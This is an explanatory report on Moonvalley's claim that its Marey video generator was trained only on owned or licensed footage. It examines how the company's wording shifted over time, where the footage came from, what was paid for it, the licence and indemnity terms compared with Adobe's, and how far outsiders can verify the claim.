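# Moonvalley's claim that its Marey video model was trained only on licensed footage

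## What did Moonvalley claim about Marey's training data?

Moonvalley was a startup that built software for generating video. Its co-founders included Naeem Talukdar, the chief executive, and Mateusz Malinowski and Mikołaj Bińkowski, two researchers who had worked on video generation at Google DeepMind. The company was founded in 2023, was based in Toronto and raised $154 million, according to BetaKit's *Moonvalley raises additional $84 million USD to meet demand*. Its main product was Marey, a model that turned written prompts, still images and reference clips into short high-definition videos for film and advertising. The model was named after Étienne-Jules Marey, a nineteenth-century pioneer of motion photography.

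Moonvalley marketed Marey as a video model trained only on footage that the company owned or had permission to use. It developed Marey with Asteria, a film and animation studio that works with generative AI and was founded by the documentary filmmaker Bryn Mooser. Moonvalley acquired Asteria in 2025, according to Hemant Taneja, chief executive of the investment firm General Catalyst, in TechCrunch's *Moonvalley's 'ethical' AI video model for filmmakers is now publicly available*. By then, Runway, Luma, Google and others were already selling video generators.

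### Why studios cared where the footage came from

A video model learns from a very large number of existing clips. A developer can license these clips by getting permission from someone entitled to give it, usually for a fee. It can also scrape them, using software to copy them from the web in bulk, usually without asking the owners. Scraped collections almost inevitably contain copyrighted work. Many AI developers defend training on them as fair use, the US legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

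In SiliconANGLE's *Moonvalley introduces a 'clean' generative video AI model for cinema and advertising* (2025), Talukdar summarised his competitors' defence as "We don't have a choice." If that is their argument, a good model trained only on licensed footage is a counterexample. It would undermine OpenAI's claim that it cannot properly train models without copyrighted material, at least if OpenAI means material it has not paid for. It would do much less damage to the position of Suno, which makes song-generating software. TechCrunch's *Moonvalley wants to build more ethical video models* recounts that Suno compared training to a child writing rock songs after listening to the genre. On that view, nobody needs permission to learn from a work, even if permission is for sale.

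In July 2025, Talukdar said in Tech Brew's *A 'clean' video generator could help Hollywood dodge legal risks* that film studios' legal teams "just can't sign off" on AI video in finished productions. If a model produced a famous character such as Shrek, he said, somebody would notice and cut the shot. He was worried that a model might instead reproduce "some random thing nobody can recognize" that someone had copyrighted 30 or 40 years earlier. A studio cannot screen for what it does not recognise, so the problem can only be dealt with in the training data. Talukdar had a commercial interest in this argument because he was selling a product meant to solve the problem. But Lydia Clougherty Jones, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, also told Tech Brew that infringement remained "top of mind" for businesses using AI.

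### How the wording changed

Moonvalley made its licensing claim before it had a fully trained video model. When TechCrunch first reported on the company's new direction, on 18 November 2024, Moonvalley presented itself as one of the few companies using exclusively licensed data from owners who had "opted in". The claim described the data Moonvalley was buying and how it planned to use that data.

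A month later, Asteria and Moonvalley announced Marey by name and said they expected to finish it by the beginning of 2025. Their announcement, which appears in Advanced Television's *Asteria, Moonvalley build clean AI model for Hollywood* (2024), described the model as relying on "ethically sourced data owned by the company". Read literally, that means Moonvalley owned all the footage, which does not fit with the licensing it had described in November. The announcement was most likely worded loosely.

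When Moonvalley launched Marey on 12 March 2025, it said in a press release, *Introducing Marey, the Most Powerful AI Video Model*, that 100 percent of the model's source data was "owned or fully licensed". Most later coverage repeated this wording. The company contrasted Marey with models built on "scraped content taken without creator consent or payment". It did not specify in the release which footage it owned. That footage could have included films from XTR, a documentary studio owned by Asteria, but Moonvalley did not make that connection. In an essay from the same period, *Our vision for generative video*, Moonvalley's founders went further and wrote that they had sourced all the training data "directly from creators" and paid for it. This is hard to reconcile with TechCrunch's account that outside partners handled the licensing.

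Some press coverage muddled the claim. TechCrunch's launch-day article, *Moonvalley releases a video generator it claims was trained on licensed content* (2025), said the company claimed that the data was "openly licensed — not copyrighted". Neither phrase is in Moonvalley's release, and both are misleading. Open licences, such as those of Creative Commons, let anybody use a work on stated terms, generally for free, whereas Moonvalley said it paid particular owners. Licensed footage is normally still under copyright, which is why a developer needs the licence.

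Marey went on general sale on 8 July 2025. Moonvalley announced that it had used "exclusively licensed, high-definition content" and "never" user-generated content. On the product page, it said "No scraped content. No user submissions. No legal gray zones." Moonvalley no longer used the word "owned", which had been in its March statement. It may have removed the owned material from the training set or begun counting it as licensed, or a copywriter may have shortened the wording. The difference would hardly matter to a customer, since a company needs nobody's permission to use its own film, but Moonvalley never publicly explained the change.

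The product page also called Marey the world's first commercially safe video model. This is doubtful because Adobe had opened a public test of its Firefly video model earlier in 2025 and, as SiliconANGLE noted at Marey's launch, already described it as commercially safe.

Moonvalley kept using the July wording. Truong (2025), in *Marey launches on Fal.ai*, a company post of 14 August, repeated it for an updated version, Marey Realism v1.5. Other firms that offered the model copied it into their documentation, including FLORA in *Marey (by Moonvalley)*. Trade journalists repeated it too. No Film School's *The First Ethically Trained and Commercially Safe AI Video Model* describes Moonvalley as "confirming" the exclusions, in words that closely follow the product page. These repetitions all come from Moonvalley's own statement, so they add no evidence for it.

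### What the company said it left out

Besides scraped video, Talukdar named two exclusions to Tech Brew in July 2025: public-domain works and user-generated content.

Leaving out public-domain works makes sense for a company selling certainty to studio lawyers, even though anyone may use such works for free. A public-domain work has no owner who can license it or vouch for it, and somebody has to establish that the copyright has expired or never existed. Clougherty Jones made much the same point to Tech Brew, saying that relying on material that is not copyrightable "still requires assurances" that it is in fact not copyrightable.

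An earlier account contradicts Talukdar's July 2025 statement that public-domain works were excluded. No Film School's *Meet "Marey," a Clean and Ethically Trained AI Video Model*, written when only selected filmmakers were about to test the model, reports that Marey's creators said they used videos they owned, videos they had paid to license, and videos in the public domain. Moonvalley may have changed the training set between the test version and the public one, or someone at the company, or the reporter, may have described it loosely. The public statements do not settle which, so the exclusion rests on Talukdar's word and applies, at most, to the model on sale when he made the statement.

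"User-generated content" could mean the clips that people post on sites such as YouTube or the material that Moonvalley's own customers upload. In the July press release, the phrase appears next to a remark about sharp pictures, which suggests the first meaning. Tech Brew's wording, "its user-generated content", and the product page's "no user submissions" suggest the second. The company quite possibly meant both.

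Moonvalley's marketing stated flatly that the company had not trained on user submissions, while its contract with customers allowed it to do so in future if a customer agreed. Section 5(b) of its *Terms of Service* (2025), updated on 5 August, permitted the company to use customers' content to provide the service, but not to train its AI systems "without your explicit opt-in consent". "Content" here covered both what customers put in and what the model generated for them.

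Training on opted-in uploads would not strictly contradict Moonvalley's claim, because a rights holder who opts in has granted a licence. But people upload things they do not own. Section 5(c) has customers promise that they hold the necessary rights, and the uploads would all be licensed only if those promises were true. There is no public sign that Moonvalley ever asked customers to opt in. The terms also let it develop new products using "Usage Data", meaning statistics about which services customers use and how, but this data contains no footage.

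### Where the claim stops

Moonvalley's statements concern the base model, the general version of Marey before any customer adapted it. The company also sold adapted versions. In July 2025 it offered enterprise customers "custom models leveraging proprietary IP", which in practice means fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of material, such as one studio's films.

One way to do this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which No Film School mentions in connection with Marey. A neural network stores what it has learned in large matrices of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, so that the adapted model computes with W + BA. Removing the product BA restores the base model exactly. This is why the makers could tell artists that such training "remains separate from the clean model itself" and that nobody else would have access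 to it. A visual artist used LoRA on a music video that Asteria produced for the musician Cuco.

The separation keeps the customer's material out of the base model, but the adapted version's output draws on both. If a studio fine-tuned Marey on a film without holding all the rights to it, Moonvalley's licences for the base model would not supply the missing rights.

The claim also does not cover the company's first product. In 2023 Moonvalley launched a text-to-video generator, free during its test period, which made clips in styles ranging from hyperrealism to anime and fantasy. It released two such models to a community of more than 100,000 users on the chat platform Discord before it changed course, according to TechCrunch. The launch post, preserved in Y Combinator's *Moonvalley*, is enthusiastic about the model's power but includes nothing about its training data. No other public account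 of that data has turned up, and it may have been licensed, scraped or a mixture.

In *Founders' Roundtable* (Talukdar, Malinowski and colleagues, undated), an interview on the company's site, Talukdar said "commercially safe" meant that the developer had trained the model only on material "fully licensed for commercial use". He acknowledged a stricter standard, under which every machine learning component in the pipeline would have to meet the same requirement, and called it "a very deep rabbit hole". He did not say that Marey met it.

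Talukdar preferred this term to "ethical". He told Tech Brew that the ethics of AI in film were for the industry to work out and that his own opinion "shouldn't matter", and in the roundtable he said he had never liked the framing of "ethical models". But Moonvalley had promised "a New Era of Ethical Content Creation" in the subtitle of its March 2025 press release, and Asteria continued to call the models ethical. The narrower term is more useful here because it is defined as a claim about licences, which could in principle be true or false.

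### What became of Marey

At Marey's general release, anyone could subscribe, from $14.99 a month, but public access was short-lived. In early 2026 Moonvalley told subscribers that it was retiring its self-serve plans and would concentrate on enterprise customers and studios. Automatic renewals would end on 23 March.

On 7 May 2026 The Information reported that Reka, a developer of AI video applications, had acquired a video-generating startup. DigitalToday, summarising the report and its two unnamed sources, said the startup was Moonvalley and the deal was an exchange of shares. Reka (2026) announced the deal in June and called it a merger; the announcement is dated 9 June on its website and 11 June on the press wire. The combined team was to work on "physical AI", systems that perceive and act in the real world, and in particular on a new model named WLAM. Reka mentioned neither Marey nor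 licensed footage. Moonvalley's assurances about Marey therefore do not automatically apply to WLAM, which Reka described as trained on first-person video and other data from the physical world.

Adobe, which had offered Marey in its products, lists it as deprecated from 11 June 2026. The list covers only Adobe's products. Several Google models have the same deprecation date, and Adobe gives only general reasons for removing models: low usage, quality concerns, expired contracts, or the end of the provider's support. The date therefore does not establish a link to the merger.

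Better evidence comes from ComfyUI, a program for assembling image and video tools into workflows. According to a notice at the top of ComfyUI's *Moonvalley video generation*, the Moonvalley API service, which connected other software to the model, "is no longer available". However, the hosting company fal.ai still has an undated page, *Marey Realism V1.5*, offering a five-second clip for $1.50. Such a page can easily stay online after the service ends, and there is no confirmation that this one still works. Studios and enterprise customers may also still have access. Moonvalley said in early 2026 that it would keep working with them, and there is no known announcement that it has stopped.

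## Where did the footage come from, and what was paid for it?

Most of what is publicly known about Marey's footage comes from Talukdar, who described the suppliers in interviews between March and August 2025. He said much of the footage was B-roll, the supporting shots of streets, skylines or hands that a crew films around the main action and often never uses.

In July 2025 Talukdar told TIME that about 80% of the footage came from independent filmmakers and agencies that had built up B-roll over the years. The 80% could be measured in hours, clips or money, and "agencies" could mean stock-footage libraries, advertising firms or talent agencies. He did not say where the other 20% came from, only that Moonvalley had licensed all of the footage from its owners.

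Talukdar told Tech Brew that footage came from independent studios, videographers, "film communities across the world" and film students who had "tons of B-roll" and no use for it. Hemmadi (2025), in *Moonvalley AI reckons Hollywood will actually like its new model*, reported deals with filmmakers on Vimeo and YouTube, and with small production companies in North America, West Africa and East Asia. These accounts are broadly consistent, and they all describe small suppliers. But none of the reporters named a supplier or quoted anyone who had sold Moonvalley footage.

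Fortune (2025) described the footage differently in December, writing that Marey drew on "open-license content" as well as material Moonvalley had explicit permission to use. This is probably the same confusion about open licences as in TechCrunch's launch coverage. If Fortune was right, some of the footage would have cost nothing.

### What "owned" may have meant

The obvious candidate for the "owned" part of Moonvalley's March 2025 claim is the documentary library that Asteria held through XTR. ETCentric's *Moonvalley and Asteria Unveil Cinematic GenVid Model Marey* (2025) mentions this library directly after the training data but does not connect the two. TechIntelPro's *Moonvalley Launches Marey* (2025), a reworked press release, comes closer to connecting them. It describes Moonvalley partnering with creators to secure datasets, "a process supported by" XTR. XTR may have contributed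 films, or its staff may have known documentary makers with footage to sell. The second reading fits better because the sentence is about partnerships with creators.

The description of the library as "owned by the company" also fits the dates poorly. It appeared in the announcement that Advanced Television carried in December 2024, before Moonvalley acquired Asteria. XTR's films then belonged to Moonvalley's partner, although "the company" in a joint announcement could loosely have meant either firm. The acquisition gave Moonvalley better grounds for saying "owned", but by July 2025 it had dropped the word.

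There is better evidence that Moonvalley filmed some of the training footage itself. Hemmadi reported that the company hired performers at Asteria, its Los Angeles studio, for clips to help train the model. A company normally owns what it films, provided the performers have signed the usual releases. Such clips are also more useful than their length suggests, because the company can stage the movements its model handles badly. But a studio shoot produces hours of footage and a video model needs far more, so these clips can only have been a small part of the training set.

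Moonvalley may also have owned some computer-generated footage. School of Motion's *Why Moonvalley's Approach to AI Video Makes Sense*, an undated summary of a podcast with Talukdar, describes a simulation environment that the company built to teach its models how cameras move. The summary does not specify whether Moonvalley trained Marey on clips rendered there, which it could have made in bulk without licensing anything. The performers' clips are therefore the only owned footage supported by a reporter's account, and it is unknown whether XTR's library went into Marey.

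### Directly from creators, or through partners?

In January 2025 Moonvalley told Bloomberg that the "vast majority" of its training data came directly from content creators and filmmakers, according to The Star's reprint of the story, *YouTubers are selling their unused video footage to AI companies*. Two months later, TechCrunch reported that partners arranged the licences and packaged the videos into datasets for Moonvalley to buy. VentureBeat, covering the same launch, wrote that the company had spent several months building direct relationships with creators. Talukdar added that most creators now approached Moonvalley.

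Both accounts can be true. The simplest explanation is that Moonvalley bought most of its footage directly and the rest through partners, since "vast majority" leaves room for a remainder. Or "directly from creators" may describe where the footage originated rather than who negotiated the deal, since a filmmaker can sign a licence that a broker drafted. Talukdar's remarks in *If Anyone Can Make A Movie Now* (Rottenberg, 2025) fit the second explanation. He spoke of agreements with "providers", who need not be the owners, and was confident that every pixel had "a direct sign-off from the owner". Moonvalley is less likely to have switched methods between January and March, because the two March accounts came out at the same launch.

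Specialist brokers were already doing the kind of work TechCrunch described. Bloomberg named two, Troveo AI and Calliope Networks, which negotiated terms with hundreds of creators, collected their footage and licensed it in bulk to AI companies. Luminate's *Protege Media Is Licensing Video to Train AI* (2025) describes another, Protege, as one of a new group of firms that also prepare the datasets. That preparation is worth money, and Talukdar said on the School of Motion podcast that "what you're really paying for is curated data".

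Moonvalley had a practical reason to use such firms, because developers wanted varied footage in large volumes. Italy Meets Hollywood's *How Creators Are Licensing Their Content to Train AI* (2025) gives at least 1,000 hours as an example, and hardly any film student has that much B-roll. Bloomberg reported that some online creators shoot hundreds of hours a year, but even if the average supplier had 100 hours to sell, Moonvalley would have needed 3,000 suppliers to reach 300,000 hours. It had about 50 employees in July 2025, according to Hemmadi. They could perhaps have handled that many contracts, but partners would have made the work much simpler, which makes TechCrunch's account easy to believe.

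It is less clear who the partners were. Troveo's chief executive, Marty Pesis, told Bloomberg that "all the companies building video models" were either working with Troveo or in its pipeline. Taken literally, that includes Moonvalley, though possibly only as a prospect, and Pesis was promoting his business. On a panel covered by Publishers Weekly, a Protege manager mentioned Moonvalley as an example of a well-funded startup using licensed content, but did not call it a client.

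### What a creator gave up, and for how long

Creators who licensed footage to Moonvalley let the company train on it for a fixed term. They also gave the company and its customers permanent permission to generate video with the finished model. Tech Brew and Hemmadi both reported this in July 2025.

Reports of the licences' fixed term vary widely. VentureBeat gave 12 months and four months as examples in March 2025. In July, Tech Brew reported a couple of years and Hemmadi two to three. Different suppliers may have had different contracts, but Moonvalley probably moved to longer terms, since Talukdar had told VentureBeat that it was still revising how it paid creators. It had good reason to, because the first major update, Marey Realism v1.5, came out five months after Marey's launch, by which time a four-month licence signed at the launch would have run out.

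When the term ends, the creator still owns the footage, because they licensed it rather than sold it. They can license it to somebody else unless they agreed to exclusivity, which none of these reports mentions. Moonvalley has to stop training on the footage, but it can keep selling access to the model, which retains what it learned from the footage.

The perpetual right also limits the repeat payments creators could expect. VentureBeat said they might be paid again "if the content continues to be used". Since Moonvalley could already generate video for ever, this presumably meant use in further training. If so, a creator would earn nothing more from Marey's continuing sales. They would also have little leverage when the licence came up for renewal, because Moonvalley could have built a new version of the model by training the old one further on other people's footage, as developers often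 do. It would have needed the original clips again only to repeat the earlier training.

Sharing revenue would have changed this. In June 2025 Mooser said that Asteria was "exploring" the idea, on top of the licensing fees (Pulliam-Moore, 2025, *Hollywood's pivot to AI video has a prompting problem*). Another company, Bria, was further along, and one of its executives told the Publishers Weekly panel that it measures how much each licensed work contributes to a generated image and divides payments among its suppliers accordingly. These accounts give no sign that Moonvalley got beyond exploring the idea.

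Andrew Graham of Creative Artists Agency (CAA), a talent agency, told Bloomberg that contracts in this market also usually barred AI companies from making digital replicas of a creator, mimicking exact scenes from the creator's channel, or using footage in ways that could damage the creator's reputation. He was describing the market in general, and Moonvalley's own contracts are not public. At Marey's launch, the company said its models would refuse to generate specific people, which would have helped with the first restriction. Because these restrictions concern what a model produces, and Moonvalley kept the right to generate video permanently, any such restrictions in its contracts would protect a creator properly only if they also outlasted the training term.

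Some of the licences may have remained in force after Moonvalley merged with Reka. A three-year licence signed in early 2025 would run until early 2028, well after the merger. Whether Reka may train its own models on that footage depends on the contracts' terms for transferring rights.

### The promise to remove footage on request

In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that Moonvalley "intends to let creators request their content be removed from its models". This could mean removing a clip from the training dataset or from a model that has already learned from it. The company can easily remove a clip from the dataset by deleting the file and leaving it out of the next round of training. Removing it from a trained model is much harder, because training on the clip slightly changed a huge number of the model's internal values, which every other clip also changed. The sure way to undo this is to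 train the model again from the beginning without the clip, which is very expensive.

Researchers have looked for ways to remove material from a model without fully retraining it, which is known as unlearning. Louis Hunt, chief executive of the detection company Valent, told an audience at the same publishing event that unlearning "has not been successful". He also said that developers often build new models on old ones rather than retraining completely, so the material does not simply disappear with the next update. Hunt was selling rights holders a way to detect the use of their work, so he had an interest in making removal sound hopeless. But the reuse he described is still a serious problem for any promise that a creator can withdraw later.

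The promise also fits poorly with the licences Talukdar described four months later. If a creator could have footage removed from a finished model at any time, Moonvalley's right to generate with that model would not be perpetual. Moonvalley may have meant only that it would leave the footage out of future training, or it may have dropped the idea. Neither Tech Brew nor Hemmadi reported a removal procedure when describing the licences in July, and it is unclear whether Moonvalley ever set one up.

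### How much footage could Moonvalley afford?

Talukdar told VentureBeat that Moonvalley paid creators by the hour or minute of footage, but he did not give a rate. The best available guide is a January 2025 Bloomberg story, in which people familiar with the negotiations said that AI companies, including Moonvalley, were paying $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished video. Most footage shot for YouTube, Instagram or TikTok sold for $1 to $2 a minute, while drone shots, 3D animation and very high-resolution (4K) video cost more. Italy Meets Hollywood gave a top rate of $6 in March. At $1 to $4 a minute, 100 hours of leftover shots would earn a filmmaker $6,000 to $24,000.

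A million hours of footage is 60 million minutes, which would cost $60 million to $240 million at Bloomberg's rates. Moonvalley had announced about $70 million in funding by March 2025. The table shows what a million hours would cost at each price, and how much footage Moonvalley could have bought with the whole $70 million.

| Price per minute | Cost of a million hours | Hours for $70 million |
|---|---|---|
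| $1 | $60 million | 1,170,000 |
| $2 | $120 million | 580,000 |
| $4 | $240 million | 290,000 |
| $6 | $360 million | 190,000 |

Moonvalley also had to pay for researchers and computing. If, for illustration, it spent a fifth of the money on footage, it could have bought about 58,000 to 233,000 hours at $1 to $4 a minute. The company raised another $84 million in July 2025, according to *Sora 2 Shook Hollywood* (Barmack, 2025). But it announced that round days after Marey's public release, so the new money probably paid for little of the footage used to train that version.

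These amounts are compatible with what Talukdar said about scale. He told TIME that Marey learned from roughly one-fifth as much data as competitors such as Google's Veo 3, and admitted that scraping would have made it more powerful "without a doubt". It is unclear how he knew the size of his competitors' datasets, since most developers keep this private. Bloomberg reported that developers sometimes need millions of hours of footage. If a competitor used five million hours, Marey's share would be one million, which Moonvalley could have afforded only at the lowest price and with almost nothing left over. If the competitor used one million, Marey's share would be 200,000 hours, at a more manageable $12 million to $48 million.

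Moonvalley's actual prices could have been quite different from the rates Bloomberg reported, which cover several buyers and only unpublished video. Moonvalley described its suppliers as interested in licensing "any video content that they own", which could include clips already online, and those may have been cheaper. A four-month licence should also cost less than a three-year one, and Bloomberg did not report how long the licences behind its rates lasted. Marey would also have learned from fewer hours of footage than Moonvalley paid for, because curation would have removed some of it.

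The size of Marey's training set is not public. If it were 20 million hours of video, the footage would have cost at least $1.2 billion at these rates, and the licensing claim would be very hard to believe. The cost calculation makes it plausible that Moonvalley licensed a few hundred thousand hours, but it cannot rule out that the company also used footage it had not paid for.

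## Whom did Moonvalley promise to protect from copyright claims?

If a small part of Marey's training footage was unlicensed, a customer who publishes a generated clip could face a copyright claim from the owner of the original. Customers usually try to shift this risk to the seller in two ways. A warranty of non-infringement is the seller's promise that the product does not violate anyone's intellectual property rights. Indemnification is a promise to cover the customer's losses and legal costs if somebody makes a specified claim. In the law firm Paul, Weiss's podcast *Indemnification Issues in the AI Space*, Anna Gressel described indemnification as a way of allocating responsibility, usually with one party agreeing to answer for what happens to another.

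A customer wants both a warranty and an indemnity because each can cover losses that the other misses. Suppose a documentary maker sues a studio over a generated shot and loses. The shot infringed nothing, so the seller did not breach its warranty, but the studio still has to pay its lawyers. An indemnity would normally cover that bill. If the studio instead discovers that a shot infringes and reshoots the scene before anybody complains, an indemnity against other people's claims may not cover the cost, because nobody has made a claim. With a warranty, the studio could try to recover that cost from the seller.

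### Two accounts from March 2025

When Moonvalley launched Marey, TechCrunch reported that the company intended to offer its users an indemnity policy. VentureBeat's launch coverage, citing a spokesperson, said Moonvalley already provided indemnification, "but only for its data collection contractors". The article contrasted Moonvalley with Adobe, which it said indemnified enterprises for using the Firefly video model.

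Both accounts could be true, since TechCrunch described a plan and VentureBeat described the position at the time. In its launch release, Moonvalley promised studios freedom from the "ethical or legal complications" of models trained on scraped video, but did not mention an indemnity.

There is no public sign that the plan for users went ahead. Tech Brew and Hemmadi both covered Marey's appeal to studios worried about copyright in July 2025, and neither reported an indemnity, although it would have been an obvious selling point. In October 2025, Moonvalley's help centre listed six documents under *Legal, Trust & Safety*: the terms of service, four policies (on prohibited use, copyright, privacy and job applicants' privacy) and an agreement for annotators, the people who label training data. It listed no enterprise terms or indemnity policy there.

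Moonvalley's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* (2025) is the closest public match for VentureBeat's "data collection contractors", because it also covers data that annotators collect. In the version of 19 December, annotators promise that their work infringes nobody's rights (section 6.2(f)) and agree to defend and indemnify Moonvalley (7.1). Moonvalley does not indemnify them, and it limits its total liability to the fees it paid the annotator for the project in question (9). Reka, which merged with Moonvalley in 2026, has a very similar document, Claru AI's *Annotator Master Services Agreement*, in which annotators also promise that they hold the rights they are granting.

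The spokesperson may have meant other contractors, such as the partners who packaged footage for Moonvalley, or an earlier version of this agreement. Alternatively, the contractors may have been indemnifying Moonvalley, and the spokesperson or the reporter got it backwards. That would be more usual, since whoever collects footage is in the best position to know who owns it. But such an indemnity would give Moonvalley little protection in a large lawsuit, because an annotator paid by the project could hardly afford to defend it against a film studio, even with the insurance the agreement lets Moonvalley require.

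### What ordinary customers agreed to

Moonvalley's public terms of service, updated on 5 August 2025, are much clearer about customers who simply subscribed. Under section 12, the customer must indemnify Moonvalley against claims related to their use of the service or to their "Content", including the videos that Marey generates for them. Read literally, if a rights holder sued Moonvalley over a customer's clip, the customer would have to pay for Moonvalley's defence, while Moonvalley controlled the case and any settlement. Section 12 contains no exception for claims caused by the training data.

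Customers acknowledge in section 5(g) that a clip may "incidentally resemble third party content", whether or not that content was in the training material. They are solely responsible under section 5(h) for how they use the clip, and must check beforehand that they have the rights they need.

This is reasonable to ask of customers if the clip contains Shrek. It is much less reasonable for the obscure older works that worried Talukdar, because customers could not check a clip against footage they had never seen. Moonvalley knew what was in its training set, so it was better able to carry this risk.

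In section 13 of its terms, Moonvalley provides the service "as is" and disclaims all warranties, expressly including non-infringement. Under section 20, the terms are the entire agreement and replace earlier "representations, statements, and understandings". A customer would therefore have trouble arguing that the product page's "No legal gray zones" was a promise in the contract.

Section 14 limits what a customer with a valid claim could recover. Moonvalley accepts no liability for lost profits or indirect losses, which could include the income from a film that a distributor has to withdraw. It caps its liability for other losses at $500 or the amount the customer paid for the services that led to the claim, whichever is greater. Customers must also bring a dispute within one year after it arises (15(e)). If that year began when the customer used the clip, rather than when a rights holder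 complained, it could easily run out before anyone noticed a problem.

The limits in section 14 do not apply to fraud, gross negligence or intentional misconduct. If Moonvalley had knowingly trained Marey on scraped footage while advertising that it used only licensed footage, a customer could argue fraud and seek more than the cap. But a more likely problem is that a supplier licensed footage without holding all the rights to it, and Moonvalley believed the supplier. That would probably be neither fraud nor gross negligence, so the cap would still apply.

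Customers who used Marey through another company's service were not clearly better protected. Under section 2(e), Moonvalley's terms prevailed over the other company's terms if the two conflicted about Moonvalley's services. Customers also agreed not to sue the other company over claims arising directly from Moonvalley's services.

### What a subscriber stood to lose

Marey's middle plan cost $34.99 a month for 250 credits, according to Tom's Guide's *The first truly copyright-free AI video generator has arrived*. Twelve monthly payments would have totaled $419.88, which is less than $500, so the cap on Moonvalley's liability would be $500. Renewals ended in March 2026, before anyone who subscribed at the general release could have made twelve payments, but the cap is the same for a shorter subscription. On the $149.99 plan, a full year of payments would have raised the cap to $1,799.88.

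A copyright owner could claim far more from the subscriber. Section 504(c) of the US Copyright Act lets an owner who registered the work in time ask for statutory damages instead of proving an actual loss. A court can normally award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. It can award as little as $200 if the infringer shows they had no reason to believe they were infringing. A Marey subscriber could cite Moonvalley's advertising to support that argument.

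Even the lowest ordinary award for one work is $250 more than the most the subscriber could recover from Moonvalley, and the highest is 60 times the cap. The subscriber would also have legal fees to pay. To recover anything, up to the $500 limit, the subscriber would first have to establish a claim against a company that had disclaimed its warranties. The subscriber's duty to indemnify Moonvalley has no cap.

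### What studios may have negotiated

We can't tell from these terms what protection large customers got. The disclaimers in section 13 apply "except as otherwise provided in a writing by us", and section 12 allows for further indemnities in separate written agreements. Studios were already working with Moonvalley on fine-tuned versions of Marey in July 2025, according to Hemmadi.

Work of that kind almost certainly needed its own contract, because the public terms barred Moonvalley from training on customers' content unless they opted in. A studio's lawyers would normally ask for an indemnity in such a contract, and Moonvalley had a strong reason to agree because it had aimed its whole pitch at those lawyers. Some studios quite likely got protection that ordinary subscribers did not, but no such contract is public.

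### Do the disclaimers undermine the training claim?

The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives several reasons why AI providers hesitate to indemnify customers. Most providers trained on scraped data, which has already led to lawsuits, and users can steer a model towards infringing output. If Moonvalley's claim was true, the first risk hardly applied to Marey, but the second still did. A customer could upload a still from somebody else's film and ask the model to animate it. Moonvalley would reasonably refuse to pay for a resulting copyright claim, however carefully it had licensed its training footage.

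Moonvalley could have covered claims caused by its own training data while excluding those caused by customers' prompts and uploads, but its public terms do not make this distinction. It may have doubted some of its suppliers' rights, or it may have been unwilling to take on an open-ended risk for customers paying as little as $14.99 a month. The second explanation is enough to explain the terms.

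The company's copyright policy is harder to reconcile with the claim. Moonvalley's undated *Copyright Policy* says the company trained its models "in accordance with applicable laws and fair use principles". A developer that has licensed all its footage does not need fair use. The policy also covers image generation and two other product names, Slate and Maker AI, so this sentence may not be about Marey. Alternatively, a lawyer may have adapted it from a standard form. The sentence is too vague to count as an admission of scraping, but Moonvalley did not repeat its licensing claim in this legal document or in its terms of service.

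### How Adobe's protection compared

Adobe (2026) offers an indemnity for its own Firefly models in its generative AI terms of 23 April 2026, but only to customers on certain business plans. It promises to defend them if somebody claims that their use of Firefly's output directly infringes copyright, trademark, publicity or privacy rights. In the same terms, Adobe disclaims any implied warranty that the output is non-infringing, so Moonvalley's disclaimer was fairly ordinary. The larger difference is that Adobe also published an indemnity for some customers.

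Adobe caps its liability under that indemnity at $10,000 per output or claim, a third of the highest ordinary statutory award for a single work. The indemnity also excludes claims that arise from modifying the output or combining it with other material, both of which film editors do routinely. Large customers can get a higher limit under enterprise agreements, according to a plan comparison from Adobe (2026).

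Adobe's lead in video may also have been smaller than VentureBeat suggested in March 2025. Adobe's October 2024 list of indemnified features included only image tools and excluded anything still in beta (Adobe, 2024). Firefly's video model had only recently entered public testing when Marey launched. Unless Adobe had changed the list by then, its standard indemnity did not cover Firefly video either.

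Adobe also offered Marey as a partner model, but the Firefly indemnity excluded models that Adobe had not trained. In *AI Studio* (2026), a help page for its stock library, Adobe told customers that it could not verify partner models' training data and that they should review each partner's terms before using the output commercially. For Marey, those terms included Moonvalley's disclaimer.

On 8 May 2026 Adobe extended protection to some partner models. Adobe's list (2026) contains only image and video models from Google and OpenAI. Marey is not on it, perhaps because Adobe was about to deprecate the model, which it did five weeks later. Under Adobe's *Creative Partner Model Supplemental Coverage* (2026), the protection applies to unmodified output and excludes claims arising from customers' own inputs or fine-tuning.

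Adobe evidently did not limit its indemnity against copyright claims to models trained only on licensed data. Eligible Adobe customers could get an indemnity for OpenAI's video output but not for Marey's, even though OpenAI says it needs copyrighted material for training. An indemnity depends on what the company offering it is willing and able to pay, so it is poor evidence of how a developer trained its model.

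## How much of the claim can an outsider check?

Moonvalley's claim has three parts, each of which needs different proof: that it bought licences for footage, that the sellers had the right to grant them, and that nothing unlicensed went into the model. Payment records could prove the purchases, but not whether a seller had permission from the musician heard in a clip, or whether an engineer had also trained the model on videos downloaded from YouTube.

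Moonvalley accepted that outsiders should be able to judge such claims. In an April 2025 roundtable, Moonvalley's Talukdar said that developers "should be transparent about the origins and licensing of their source material".

### Did Moonvalley buy licences?

A signed licence or a supplier's confirmation of a sale would settle this. Neither is public, but the indirect evidence is good. Bloomberg's report that Moonvalley was paying for unpublished video relied on people familiar with the negotiations, so it does not depend entirely on the company's word. The talent agency CAA and Comcast Ventures, which according to Barmack invested in the July 2025 funding round, also had good reason to ask for the contracts. Comcast owns Universal, which had joined Disney in suing the image generator Midjourney a month earlier. Both investors would have been embarrassed if Moonvalley had no licences, though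 neither has published what it checked.

Moonvalley therefore very likely bought a lot of footage. But a company can buy footage and also scrape more, so this evidence doesn't show that Marey was trained only on licensed footage.

Other developers have published more about their models. Meta's *Movie Gen* (2024) describes the architecture of a video generator with 30 billion parameters and how Meta curated its data. *MarDini* (2024), from a smaller project, reports that its video model was trained exclusively on a licensed dataset from Shutterstock. This claim still rests on the developers' word, but a sceptical reader can ask Shutterstock about it because the paper names the supplier.

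Searches of the web and research preprints found no technical report or dataset list for Marey. The press coverage discussed above names no licensor and mentions no outside audit. A licensor may still have identified itself publicly, since a search could easily miss a small supplier's announcement.

### Did the sellers hold the rights?

Film distributors normally ask for a chain of title, the documents showing that whoever licenses a work holds the rights being licensed. Even a short clip can need several chains of title.

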